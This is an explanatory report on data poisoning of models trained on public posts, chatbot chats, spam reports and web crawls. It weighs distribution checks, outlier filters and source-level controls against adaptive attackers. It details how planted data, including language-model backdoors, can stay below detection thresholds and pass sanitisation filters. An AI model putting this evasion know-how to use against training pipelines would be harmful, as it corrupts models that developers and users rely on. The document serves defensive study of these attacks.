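# Training AI models on public and user-controlled data: poisoning risks and statistical filters

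## Open data streams and how they can be poisoned

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. It is possible wherever a developer trains on material that strangers can write, as much of the industry does. Companies train chatbots on social media posts and people's conversations with earlier chatbots, spam filters on messages that recipients report, and image generators on pictures that anyone can put on a web page. An open data stream is a continuing source of data that people outside the developer's control can add to. Developers screen these streams with statistical filters, most of which flag unusual data. Such a filter may handle ordinary junk well but still fail against someone who expects the filter.

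Some poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) mention two cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it, and a group of extremists submitted pictures of wheeled portable ovens to Google's image search under the tag "Jewish baby strollers". In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft engineers Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because developers depended on uncurated public datasets and had no standard way to detect tampering.

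### From a post to a trained model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In training, a program gives the function an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word. For a spam filter, the example is a message and the desired output is the label "spam" or "not spam". The model's behaviour comes from a great many of these small adjustments rather than from written rules, so anyone who supplies a training example influences that behaviour slightly.

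Developers train large language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and is a very large run on general text. Fine-tuning, which companies often call post-training, is a later, smaller run that shapes how the model behaves. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the same order and adds a further stage, improvement after deployment. This last stage makes the process a loop, because people's use of the model produces data that the developer uses to train it again.

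An outsider has some influence at every stage of the loop. First, people post comments, start chats, press buttons or put up web pages, and most streams require at most a free account. The developer then collects this data by crawling web pages or copying its own service's logs, and an outsider can influence this step through timing and through the sites the developer trusts. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a company that scrapes a well-known website for data on oil futures. An intruder who breaks into that website can write the company's training data without breaking into the company's own systems.

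Developers then filter the data. Meta, for example, describes removing duplicates and low-quality content before training. Any such rule has a threshold, and people can write content that passes it. A less obvious weakness is the filter's picture of normal data, which usually comes from a reference set that the developer believes to be clean. If the developer takes that set from last month's stream, the people who contributed to the stream helped define what the filter treats as normal.

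Outsiders do not run the training itself, but they can try out the finished model, see whether their contribution had any effect, and adjust it before the next round. (Cinà and colleagues also treat the case of a developer who hands the whole training run to an untrusted contractor. That is a different problem: the contractor can tamper with the procedure, and no filter on incoming data would help.)

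### Five streams, and who trains on them

The social network X may share its users' public posts with xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, for training. X includes data about the posts, such as engagement and reposts, so an account that never posts can still contribute data by reacting to other users' posts.

OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on users' conversations to improve it, unless they opt out, according to the company's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The same applies to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

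Most chatbots let users vote on each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If a user presses either one, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out of training, and X has the same rule for Grok. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a user who has switched training off and then sends feedback also sends Google up to the last 24 hours of chats.

*Spam and malware reports.* When a mail or antivirus provider trains its filter on users' reports, every user can label training data. Marshall and colleagues describe how an attacker could submit a legitimate antivirus program as malware, so that the retrained detector blocks it on customers' machines.

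*Web crawls.* Meta says it regularly adds data from public sources, among other sources, on a "rolling, ongoing basis", and that it generally trains a model on trillions of tokens (a token is a word, part of a word, or a small piece of an image or sound). It is harder to find out which sites a developer crawls. PYMNTS reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets or named sources in their first disclosures under California's law on training-data transparency.

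Large developers now generally train on users' chats by default. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot's Privacy Settings*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as doing so, and Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (September 2026) adds Grok. Anthropic, which adopted the practice late, presents the change in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) as a choice that users make at sign-up or in a pop-up window. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because Anthropic may use the data unless the user disables the setting.

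| Company | What it trains on by default | How a user withdraws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex content from personal accounts | Account settings (full Codex environments have their own) | OpenAI |
| Google | Gemini chats and uploads | Turn off "Keep Activity", or use temporary chats | Google, Engadget |
| Anthropic | Claude chats and coding sessions on Free, Pro and Max plans | Account setting | Anthropic, Wheeler |
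| Microsoft | Copilot conversations, but not voice | Account setting | Engadget |
| X and xAI | Public posts, engagement data, Grok chats | Account setting; a private account keeps posts out | X |
| Meta | Public Facebook and Instagram posts, Meta AI chats | A form for objections in the EU and UK; nothing in the US | Meta, Engadget |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' chats by default, so the chat data they train on comes mostly from consumer accounts, which are also the cheapest to open.

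Settings that let users opt out of training exist for privacy and do little against poisoning, because an adversary leaves training switched on. They may even help the adversary slightly by removing honest data. For example, 1,000 planted conversations among a million make up 0.1 percent of the data. If half of the honest users opt out, that share rises to about 0.2 percent.

Other privacy rules affect a defender's work more directly. Anthropic keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training, which gives it time to search old chats for a bad batch. But Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that data from a user who later opts out stays in models already trained. Planted data would presumably stay too until Anthropic trained a replacement. At Google, human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and suggest better answers, and they might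 well notice a strange conversation. But Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, so those reviewers could not tell that the same account had sent 400 similar chats.

Infobae reported in *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026) that, from 29 November 2026, OpenAI will also train on personal-account sessions of Daybreak Blue, its access tier for cybersecurity specialists, even if the user has switched training off. After complaints, OpenAI promised a separate opt-out but has not yet given details. This data stream is less open than ordinary chat because OpenAI grants access through a programme for trusted users.

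### What an adversary wants, knows and controls

Cinà and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by three aims, using the example of a model that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs. An adversary who wants *general degradation* (the survey's term is indiscriminate poisoning) tries to make the model useless by causing as many errors as possible on ordinary signs. A *targeted error* leaves the model working but makes it misread particular pictures the adversary chose in advance. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, the model might read stop signs correctly unless they have a certain sticker on them. For a chatbot, the corresponding results would be worse answers overall, a falsehood about one company or person, and a change of behaviour whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase.

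How hard each aim is depends on the poison rate, written ε, which is the share of the training data that the adversary controls. Training lowers the average loss over everything in the set, so what the developer actually minimises is

(1 − ε) × (average loss on clean data) + ε × (average loss on poison).

At ε = 0.001, clean data outweighs poisoned data 999 to 1 wherever the two conflict, so it is very hard to degrade the model's general performance. Planting a backdoor is easier because honest writers have no reason to use the trigger. The clean data therefore hardly constrains how the model responds to the trigger, and the small poisoned share can determine that response. A low ε does not guarantee safety. In one experiment, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

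Older studies used much larger shares of poisoned data. Cinà and colleagues call a poison rate "small" if it is 10 percent or less of the training set. For a model that trains on one trillion tokens, 10 percent would be 100 billion tokens, far more than any commenter will write. Results from small image datasets may overstate or understate the risk for a web crawl, so applying them there requires care.

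When judging a filter, the most important thing to establish about the adversary's knowledge is whether it includes the filter itself. An adaptive adversary knows or guesses the filter's rule and designs the poison to pass it, so a defence is poorly tested if its designers have tried it only against attackers who don't know the rule. Researchers often assume that the adversary has complete knowledge of the system, which is called the white-box setting. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that this is not always realistic but consider it useful as a worst case.

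Knowing the clean data also helps an adversary imitate it. With a similar dataset, the adversary can train a stand-in model to test the poison before releasing it into the real stream; the survey reports that such attacks often also work on the real model. Anyone can copy public posts and web pages, but an adversary who can't see other people's private chats has to guess what normal traffic looks like or use collections that researchers have published.

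An adversary can also benefit from knowing the test set, the inputs on which the finished model will have to perform. To cause a targeted error, the adversary needs to know the exact inputs, and Cinà and colleagues do not expect an attack built around one picture to work on others of the same class. Knowing which tests the developer runs before release would also help, since the adversary could try not to lower those scores.

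Poisoning attacks differ in what the adversary controls. An adversary who controls only the labels can flip them, for example by reporting a competitor's newsletter as spam. One who controls only the content, while honest people assign the labels, can attempt a clean-label attack, which uses small changes to an item to corrupt the model while the item's label remains correct. Checking labels by hand would catch flipped labels but miss clean-label attacks. In an open stream, the adversary can usually also choose how many accounts to use and whether to post everything at once or a little every day. Spreading a thousand posts across a thousand accounts may make them look like public opinion rather than the work of one person.

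### Three families of control

A distribution check tests whether a whole batch of data, such as one day's posts, differs from a reference batch. An outlier filter scores each data point by how unusual it is and drops those above a threshold. A source-level control assesses or restricts the account, site or user that the data comes from, regardless of what any single item looks like.

All three act before training. Cinà and colleagues describe other defences that change the training procedure, inspect or repair the trained model, reconstruct a backdoor's trigger, or screen inputs when the model is in use.

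Every filter threshold has a drawback, usually measured by the false positive rate, the share of clean items that the filter wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 percent, a filter applied to ten million honest posts discards 100,000 of them. The losses will be uneven because the items a filter flags as unusual are often just rare, such as posts in a minority language or a security researcher's session full of malicious code.

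Distribution checks and outlier filters share a premise, which Marshall and colleagues state as "Poisoning injects outlying training samples." More precisely, both methods assume that poison strong enough to matter must look different from clean data. There is a decent argument for this assumption. If a product's honest ratings average 7 out of 10, an adversary who controls 1 percent of all ratings and wants to lower the average to 6 would need planted ratings that average −93. With so small a share, each planted item must be extreme to have the intended effect, which makes it easy to spot.

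The argument holds for an average, but a model is much more complicated. A backdoor can leave the model's typical behaviour unchanged, so the attacker does not need items that conflict strongly with the clean data.

Even for an average, the argument weakens as the adversary's share grows. With 20 percent of the ratings, the adversary can lower the average from 7 to 6 by planting ratings of 2. An outlier filter would have little basis for flagging them, because any disappointed customer might leave a 2. A distribution check would probably detect the drop, but it would detect the same drop if the product had become worse. Telling the two cases apart requires a source-level control that can reveal that one person is responsible for a fifth of the ratings.

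## Daily distribution checks: what Microsoft and government guidance asks for

In their 2019 threat-modelling guide, a reference for security reviews, Marshall and colleagues tell Microsoft's teams to measure the variation in their training data every day and raise an alert when it changes, which is the simplest form of distribution check. They also tell teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and whoever supplies it.

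Alongside the daily check, the guide has reviewers ask whether the team would know if someone had tampered with the data, could trace a bad item to the point where it entered the dataset, and could quarantine the item and retrain, or return to an earlier version of the model. Teams should also learn the "statistical norms" of their data so that they can recognise departures from them. The guide rates targeted poisoning as critical and indiscriminate poisoning as important, but recommends the same measures for both, including the daily check and reject-on-negative-impact, a filter on single items. Its advice on the daily check does not specify which features to measure, which statistic to use, or how large a change should trigger the alert.

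### Newer guidance and the EU rule

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, an information sheet for organisations that use AI in their daily work. It recommends detecting anomalies before training and sanitising the data before every training run, including fine-tuning. It also recommends comparing the distribution of the training data with that of the test data, and handling new user feedback under the same security standards as the original training data. For very large models, the agencies consider it impractical at present to prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data, and describe the work as "a best-effort endeavor".

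*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is a catalogue of attacks and defences that the US standards institute NIST offers as voluntary guidance. NIST reports that poisoning that degrades a whole model usually shows up in ordinary performance figures such as accuracy, but only after the developer has paid for the training. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Cleaning the training data works better against backdoors when the adversary controls a relatively large share of the data, and less well against stealthy attacks. NIST also warns that finding poison in a large training corpus may be very difficult.

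The EU AI Act contains a binding rule on data poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people for jobs or credit. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour and to include, "where appropriate", technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. If the systems keep learning after release, their developers must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become the input for later operations. The article doesn't mention daily distribution checks, though they could serve as one of the detection measures.

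These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Most systems already on the market by those dates will fall under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation also lets some systems meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by complying with the EU's separate law on the security of digital products. An ordinary chatbot that trains on its users' conversations is not high-risk for that reason alone, which leaves much of the open data described so far outside Article 15.

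### How a daily check works

A company that trains a chatbot on public posts might collect a million of them every day. It can't compare two days' posts directly, because almost every post is different, so it first chooses measurable properties, called features, such as a post's length, its language, whether it contains a link, or the age of the account that posted it. The check can't detect a change that doesn't affect the chosen features.

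Next the company chooses a reference set, such as the previous day's posts, posts from the same weekday over the past two months, or a collection that staff have read and approved. It then picks one of several standard comparison methods and uses it to compare each new day's posts with the reference set.

The chi-squared test suits features with a few possible values, such as language. For each value i, let Eᵢ be the number of posts the company would expect from the reference shares, and Oᵢ the number it observes. Then

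χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Suppose the reference is 60 percent English, 30 percent Spanish and 10 percent other languages, and a sample of 1,000 new posts contains 570, 310 and 120. The three terms are 1.5, 0.33 and 4, so χ² is about 5.8. With three categories, chance alone produces a χ² above 5.99 in 5 percent of samples, so this sample just passes. With 10,000 posts and the same percentages, χ² would be about 58, far above that threshold. The test checks for a difference of any size, and with enough data it nearly always finds one.

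For a numerical feature such as length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares cumulative shares. Let F(x) be the share of posts with length x or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 40 percent of the reference posts and 43 percent of the new posts have at most 100 characters, the gap at that length is 3 percentage points, so D is at least 3 points. At the usual 5 percent level, the difference is statistically significant when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the two batches. With a million posts in each batch, a gap of about 0.19 percentage points is enough.

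Other measures give the size of a difference without asking whether chance could explain it. Lenders use the population stability index to see whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit score. With pᵢ as the reference share of value i and qᵢ as the new share,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large one. The language example gives 0.0055, whether the sample has 1,000 posts or 10,000. The index breaks down when a value is missing from the reference, because the formula then divides by zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2:

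JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common.

All of these look at one feature at a time, whereas maximum mean discrepancy compares whole items. A program turns each post into a list of numbers, often using a neural network, and a function rates how similar any two posts are. The company then averages the similarity separately for pairs of reference posts, pairs of new posts, and pairs with one of each. If both batches come from the same source, the three averages should differ only by chance. If the mixed pairs are less alike than the others, the batches differ, even if no single feature shows the difference.

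The company has to set an alarm threshold for whichever measure it uses. A textbook significance level is a poor choice at this scale, as the chi-squared example suggests, so a sensible team checks how much the measure varied over several ordinary months and sets the threshold above most of that variation. This keeps false alarms tolerable, but it also determines how far an adversary can shift the measure without setting off the alarm.

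After an alarm, the company keeps the batch out of training until someone has examined it. If the model has already learned from it, Marshall and colleagues want the team to work out how much data is affected, quarantine it and retrain. The team can do this only if the company has kept its daily batches, a record of which batch went into which model, and a model from before the problem began. The NSA recommends an append-only, cryptographically signed record of changes to the data for this. NIST describes a technique called poison forensics, which starts from an attack discovered in a model already in use and traces it back to the training items that caused it, so it can find poisoned data that a daily check missed.

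### Data validation at Google

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system Google has used for checks of this kind. At the time, hundreds of product teams used it to monitor several petabytes of data a day. For each new batch, the software computes summary statistics and compares them with a schema, which lists the features that must be present, their types and their permitted values. The software drafts the schema from existing data, and engineers then correct it. When a batch violates the schema, an engineer decides whether the data is wrong or the schema is out of date.

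The system also compares the distribution of a feature between successive batches, and between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use. Statistical tests such as chi-squared were too sensitive on batches of this size, and product teams found it hard to choose a sensible threshold for more abstract measures of distance. For features with discrete values, the engineers instead measured the largest change in any one value's share of the data. This lets a team write a rule that people understand, for example that no country's share of the traffic may change by more than one percentage point.

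Breck and colleagues built the system mainly to find mistakes. In their leading example, an engineer reorganises some code and accidentally sets a feature to −1 for part of the data, and the next model trains on the error. A bug like this isn't designed to stay below the threshold, and it often changes a large share of the data at once, so the system's success with bugs is weak evidence of how well it would perform against an adaptive adversary.

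### The most that poison can change

The total variation distance gives a simple limit on the difference any distribution check has to work with. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of items. The set can be as broad as posts with links or as specific as posts that mention a certain company on a Tuesday. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

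Let P be the distribution of honest posts, Q the distribution of planted posts, and ε the poison rate. The company receives the mixture S = (1 − ε)P + εQ. For any set of posts A,

S(A) − P(A) = (1 − ε)P(A) + εQ(A) − P(A) = ε × (Q(A) − P(A))

Q(A) and P(A) are probabilities, so they differ by at most 1, and S(A) and P(A) therefore differ by at most ε. This holds for every set A, so the total variation distance between the poisoned stream and the honest one is at most ε, whatever the adversary writes. An adversary with 0.1 percent of the posts cannot move the share of posts with any given feature by more than 0.1 percentage points, even by posting the same message a thousand times.

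This limit also applies to most of the measures above. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and Google's measure are gaps for particular sets of items, so poison can raise them by at most ε. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the poisoned and honest streams also stays at or below ε. Under maximum mean discrepancy, the distance between the poisoned and honest streams is exactly ε times the distance between the planted and honest posts.

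The chi-squared statistic and the population stability index have no such ceiling, because both grow sharply when values that were almost absent from the reference become common. If ten posts a day normally contain a certain phrase and today a thousand do, the χ² term for that phrase is about 98,000. Such a jump is the defender's best opportunity to detect poisoning, but only if the company was already counting that phrase, one of millions it might have counted.

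Even with this limit, a small amount of poison can be detectable in a big enough batch, because chance variation there is tiny. The honest stream's own movement is what protects the adversary. If honest posts have already moved a distance d from the reference, poison can bring the total distance to at most d + ε. On any day when d + ε is below the alarm threshold, no choice of poison can trigger the alarm.

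### A thousand posts in a million

The company's million daily posts show how much this matters. Suppose 5 percent of them normally contain a link, and people decide independently of one another whether to include one. The share will then vary from day to day by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.00022

or 0.022 percentage points. An adversary now replaces 1,000 ordinary posts with 1,000 that all contain a link, so ε is 0.1 percent. About 50 of the replaced posts would have had a link anyway. The net gain is 950, and the share rises from 5 to 5.095 percent. That is more than four standard deviations, which chance alone would produce about once in 200 years of daily checks. (If the reference is only yesterday's posts, it has chance variation of its own, and the rise shrinks to about three deviations.)

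Real people's posts are not independent, because many people share links to the same news story and post differently at weekends. If the share of posts with links normally swings by 0.5 percentage points from day to day, the adversary's 0.095 points are less than a fifth of that.

A more sophisticated statistic would not help the company here. The table below gives each measure's value on the day of the attack and on a day with no attack when the share happens to rise by half a point.

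| Measure | 1,000 planted posts | Honest rise of 0.5 points | Customary alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a share | 0.095 points | 0.5 points | The team's choice |
| χ² | 19 | 526 | 3.84 |
| Population stability index | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.000003 | 0.00009 | The team's choice |

At its usual significance level, the chi-squared test flags both days, while the stability index flags neither. No threshold on any of the four measures would flag the attack but pass the honest day, because each measure grows with the size of the change, and the honest change is larger.

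To keep false alarms rare, the company might set its alarm at three times the usual swing, or 1.5 points. On a day when the share would otherwise be average, the adversary would need to plant about 15,800 posts to reach that threshold. The earlier backdoor experiment needed about 250 documents in total. If 250 posts with links arrived on a single day, they would raise the share by 0.024 points, which is about one standard deviation even in the ideal stream where people post independently.

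An adversary who knows the check can do better still by including a link in just 5 percent of the planted posts, which leaves the share unchanged. The company could respond by monitoring more features, since it is harder to imitate honest posts in 10,000 ways than in one. But 10,000 tests at the 5 percent level produce about 500 false alarms a day. The standard correction divides the 5 percent among all the tests, so a result must reach nearly 4.6 standard deviations to raise an alarm. The planted links, at 4.4, would then go undetected even in the ideal stream.

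Dividing the data by topic is more promising. If the 1,000 planted posts all concern one company, and people write 20,000 posts a day about that company, the poison rate within the topic is 5 percent. The share of links there rises by 4.75 points, which is hard to miss against a swing of 0.5 points. In practice, a small topic will swing more than the whole stream, and the developer has to think of the right topic before the attack. Still, I think checking sensitive topics separately is the most useful improvement on the advice to measure variation daily. It makes most sense where the developer can name in advance the subjects that someone would pay to influence.

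A team that watches for rare phrases also has to choose its statistic carefully. When a phrase goes from ten posts a day to a thousand, χ² rises sharply, but the population stability index rises by only about 0.005. A company using the usual threshold of 0.1 would miss the change.

### False alarms from real events

Legitimate data sometimes changes far more than an attacker could make it change. An election, an earthquake or a popular new phone can alter what millions of people write about within an hour and trigger an alert. NSA lists more routine causes: a supplier switches a measurement from miles to kilometres, a new type of malware appears, or a merger changes which employees open which files.

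NSA suggests using the speed of a change to tell honest drift from an attack. Gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attempt to compromise the model. This is a reasonable way to decide which alarm to investigate first, but it is not a reliable test for poisoning, because an event such as an earthquake can change legitimate data abruptly and a patient attacker can poison data gradually.

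Real events also make planted posts easier to hide. On election night the team expects an alarm and can explain it innocently, so planted posts about a candidate may get less scrutiny than on a quiet day. If the team raises the threshold after a run of false alarms, an adversary can shift the data further without triggering an alarm on every later day too. Holding back the whole batch is safer, but the model then learns nothing about the election from that day's posts.

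Collecting more data of the same kind may not show whether a change is an attack. NIST reports a finding that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. A sudden rise in an odd phrase could be a backdoor trigger or a new joke, and, as with the falling ratings, the defender needs a source-level control to tell which.

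### A reference set that is already poisoned

A distribution check detects change, so it misses poison that was present from the start. Suppose the adversary had begun planting 1,000 posts with links every day before the company collected its reference set. The reference share and today's share would both be 5.095 percent, so the check would find no difference. If the adversary then stopped, the share would fall to 5 percent, and a sufficiently sensitive check would flag the first clean day.

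Using yesterday's posts as the reference makes this worse. The check can detect the attack only on the day it begins, because from the next day on the reference includes the planted posts.

An older, fixed reference set gives an adversary less opportunity, particularly if the company collected it before anyone had a reason to attack. But language and news change, so honest data drifts away from the old reference, and the team has to raise its threshold or accept constant alarms. NSA recommends digitally signing a dataset when it arrives, which addresses a different part of the problem. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the data since, but not that the data was clean on arrival.

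The company could also have people read a random sample of the reference set. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, a sample of 1,000 posts has a 37 percent chance of containing no planted posts. Reviewers would have to read about 3,000 posts for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. They would still have to recognise it as planted.

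## Outlier filters on spam and film-review data

A daily distribution check can flag a batch of data, but an outlier filter is needed to pick out the bad items in it. Much of the early research on these filters used email and film reviews. Both are open to outsiders, since anyone who knows an address can send mail to it and most review sites require only an account. The models in this research are small and learn mainly from which words a text contains, so researchers can work out exactly why a filter works or fails.

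### A spam filter that trains on incoming mail

SpamBayes is a free spam filter that learns from mail labelled as spam or good. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that outsiders could make it useless by sending it mail. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. They also assumed that the attackers could write any message text, and that the organisation always labelled the attackers' messages correctly, as spam.

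Correct labels are no protection here, because of the way SpamBayes learns. It gives every word a score. If s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of good messages that contain it, the score is

s / (s + h)

apart from a correction that matters mostly for rare words. The program then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most telling words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, a message counts as good up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Spam full of ordinary words raises s for all of those words.

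If an organisation has 5,000 spam and 5,000 good messages, a word that occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the good ones has a spam score of about 0.05. Adding 101 spam messages that all contain the word raises its score to 0.51. For a word that occurs in only ten good messages and no spam, the same number of new spam messages containing it raises the score from 0 to 0.91.

Nelson and colleagues tested this with a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. They added 101 messages, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from a collection of Usenet posts. The retrained filter misclassified 36 percent of good mail. An English dictionary also worked, but less well, because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

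The attackers contributed about 1 percent of the messages but a much larger share of the text. When Nelson and colleagues raised the share of messages to 2 percent, the planted mail contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, or 86 percent of all the words. A simple limit on message length would have stopped this version of the attack. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and expect an attack with fewer words to be harder to detect.

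They also tested a targeted attack that needs much less text. It aims to keep one particular message from arriving, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attackers send spam containing words they expect to appear in the bid. With 300 planted messages, a training set of 5,000, and correct guesses for only 30 percent of the words, the attack changed the filter's classification of 12 out of 20 target messages.

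### Testing each message by its effect

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called reject-on-negative-impact, which judges a message by its effect on the model rather than its appearance. The defender draws 20 messages from the existing pool, trains one small filter on them and another on the same 20 plus the new message, and compares their mistakes on 50 other messages. The defender does this five times with different samples and rejects the new message if it causes too many extra mistakes on average.

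The training set is deliberately small because one message among 21 has a large effect, while the effect of one among 10,000 is too small to measure. In the test, every dictionary message made the filter lose at least 6.8 good messages on average, while no ordinary spam message made it lose more than 4.4. A threshold between those figures caught all of the dictionary mail and wrongly flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. With a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent.

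The defence failed completely against the targeted attack. Mail that resembles a future bid does not worsen the filter's results on the 50 test messages, because the bid is not among them. Microsoft's guide still recommends the method against targeted poisoning, but it would help only if the defender had already put the threatened message, or something close to it, into the test sample.

Computing time is another limit. Training SpamBayes on 20 messages takes almost no time, so a mail provider can do several training runs for each new message. But a developer measuring each document's effect on a large language model would need a separate training run for every document.

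### False reports to Gmail

Spammers have tried to poison a working filter in the opposite direction, to get their mail through. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly report huge amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so his account is first-hand, but he doesn't disclose how many reports each attempt involved or whether any changed the filter.

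He recommends three countermeasures. A provider should limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses, for example by giving each additional report from the same user less weight. The provider should also run the newly trained filter and the old one on the same mail and compare their decisions. Finally, it should keep a curated set of attacks and normal messages that any new filter must classify correctly before release.

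None of these measures checks whether an individual message is unusual. Limiting each user's influence is a source-level control, which suits this attack because a false report can concern a typical piece of spam. The adversary has to acquire many accounts to hide the number of reports. Comparing the old and new filters resembles applying reject-on-negative-impact to a whole batch, and it can likewise miss the attack if the comparison mail doesn't include the kind of mail the adversary wants to affect.

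### Five ways to score an outlier

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang gave outlier filters a much harder test in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) by building attacks specifically to pass five common filters. Their main text datasets were emails from the Enron corporation, labelled as spam or good, and film reviews from IMDB, labelled as positive or negative.

The model in these experiments is a linear classifier. A program turns each text into a list x of word counts, with one entry for every word in the vocabulary. The label y is +1 or −1. Training produces a list of weights θ, one per word. The classifier multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results to get θ·x, and uses the sign of the total as its answer. To filter the data, the defender scores every item, discards the highest-scoring 5 percent in each class, and trains on the rest.

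The L2 filter measures the distance from an item to the average of its class, called the centroid and written μ_y:

‖x − μ_y‖

All words count equally, so a review full of unusual place names scores high even though place names don't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film.

The slab filter avoids this by measuring distance only along the line between the two centroids, the direction in which the classes differ on average:

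|(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

The loss filter uses a model instead of averages. The defender trains a classifier on all the data and discards the items that it fits worst:

max(0, 1 − y(θ·x))

The hinge loss is zero when the classifier puts an item on the correct side with some margin, and it grows without limit as the item moves further onto the wrong side.

Singular-value decomposition, or SVD, finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The SVD filter assumes that honest data lies mostly within a limited number of these directions and measures how much of an item lies outside them. With the directions as the columns of a matrix V, the score is

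‖x − VVᵀx‖

The k-nearest-neighbour filter discards isolated items. It scores each item by the distance to its k-th closest neighbour in the dataset, and Koh and colleagues set k to 5.

All five filters define normal using the full dataset, including the planted items. They also discard legitimate data even when there is no attack. A rule that always discards 5 percent of the data then has a false positive rate of 5 percent.

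### Three percent of planted data

The attackers could add poisoned items equal to at most 3 percent of the clean data. For the Enron set, that is 124 messages on top of 4,137. Each filter discards about 213 messages, so it could have removed every poisoned message along with about 89 clean ones. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and counted an attack as successful only if it raised the error rate against every filter.

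| Dataset | Training items | Features per item | Error on clean data | Highest error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Little change |

On Enron's 1,035 test messages, the attack raised the number of mistakes from about 30 to about 245, or 24 percent. Two older attacks, a standard method from earlier research and one from 2017, reached only about 10 percent error because the filters removed many of their planted messages. A developer who had tested only against those two attacks would have thought the filters fairly effective.

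Poisoning 3 percent of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because training minimises a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes, such as the hinge loss. Developers use a substitute because counting mistakes gives a training program no gradual slope to follow. The hinge loss has no upper limit, so one planted message far on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary can count for as much as dozens of genuine ones. If training directly minimised the number of mistakes, Koh and colleagues note, an adversary with a share ε of the data could add at most ε / (1 − ε) to the error rate on the training set, or about 3 points here.

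### Why the planted messages pass

Several filters fail because planted items make one another look normal. The k-nearest-neighbour filter is the clearest case. Suppose an adversary plants six identical messages, unlike anything else in the data. Each has five others at distance zero, so its fifth-neighbour distance is zero, the lowest possible score. A single strange message would have scored very high. (Deleting exact duplicates would not help much, because small random differences between the copies leave them almost as close together.)

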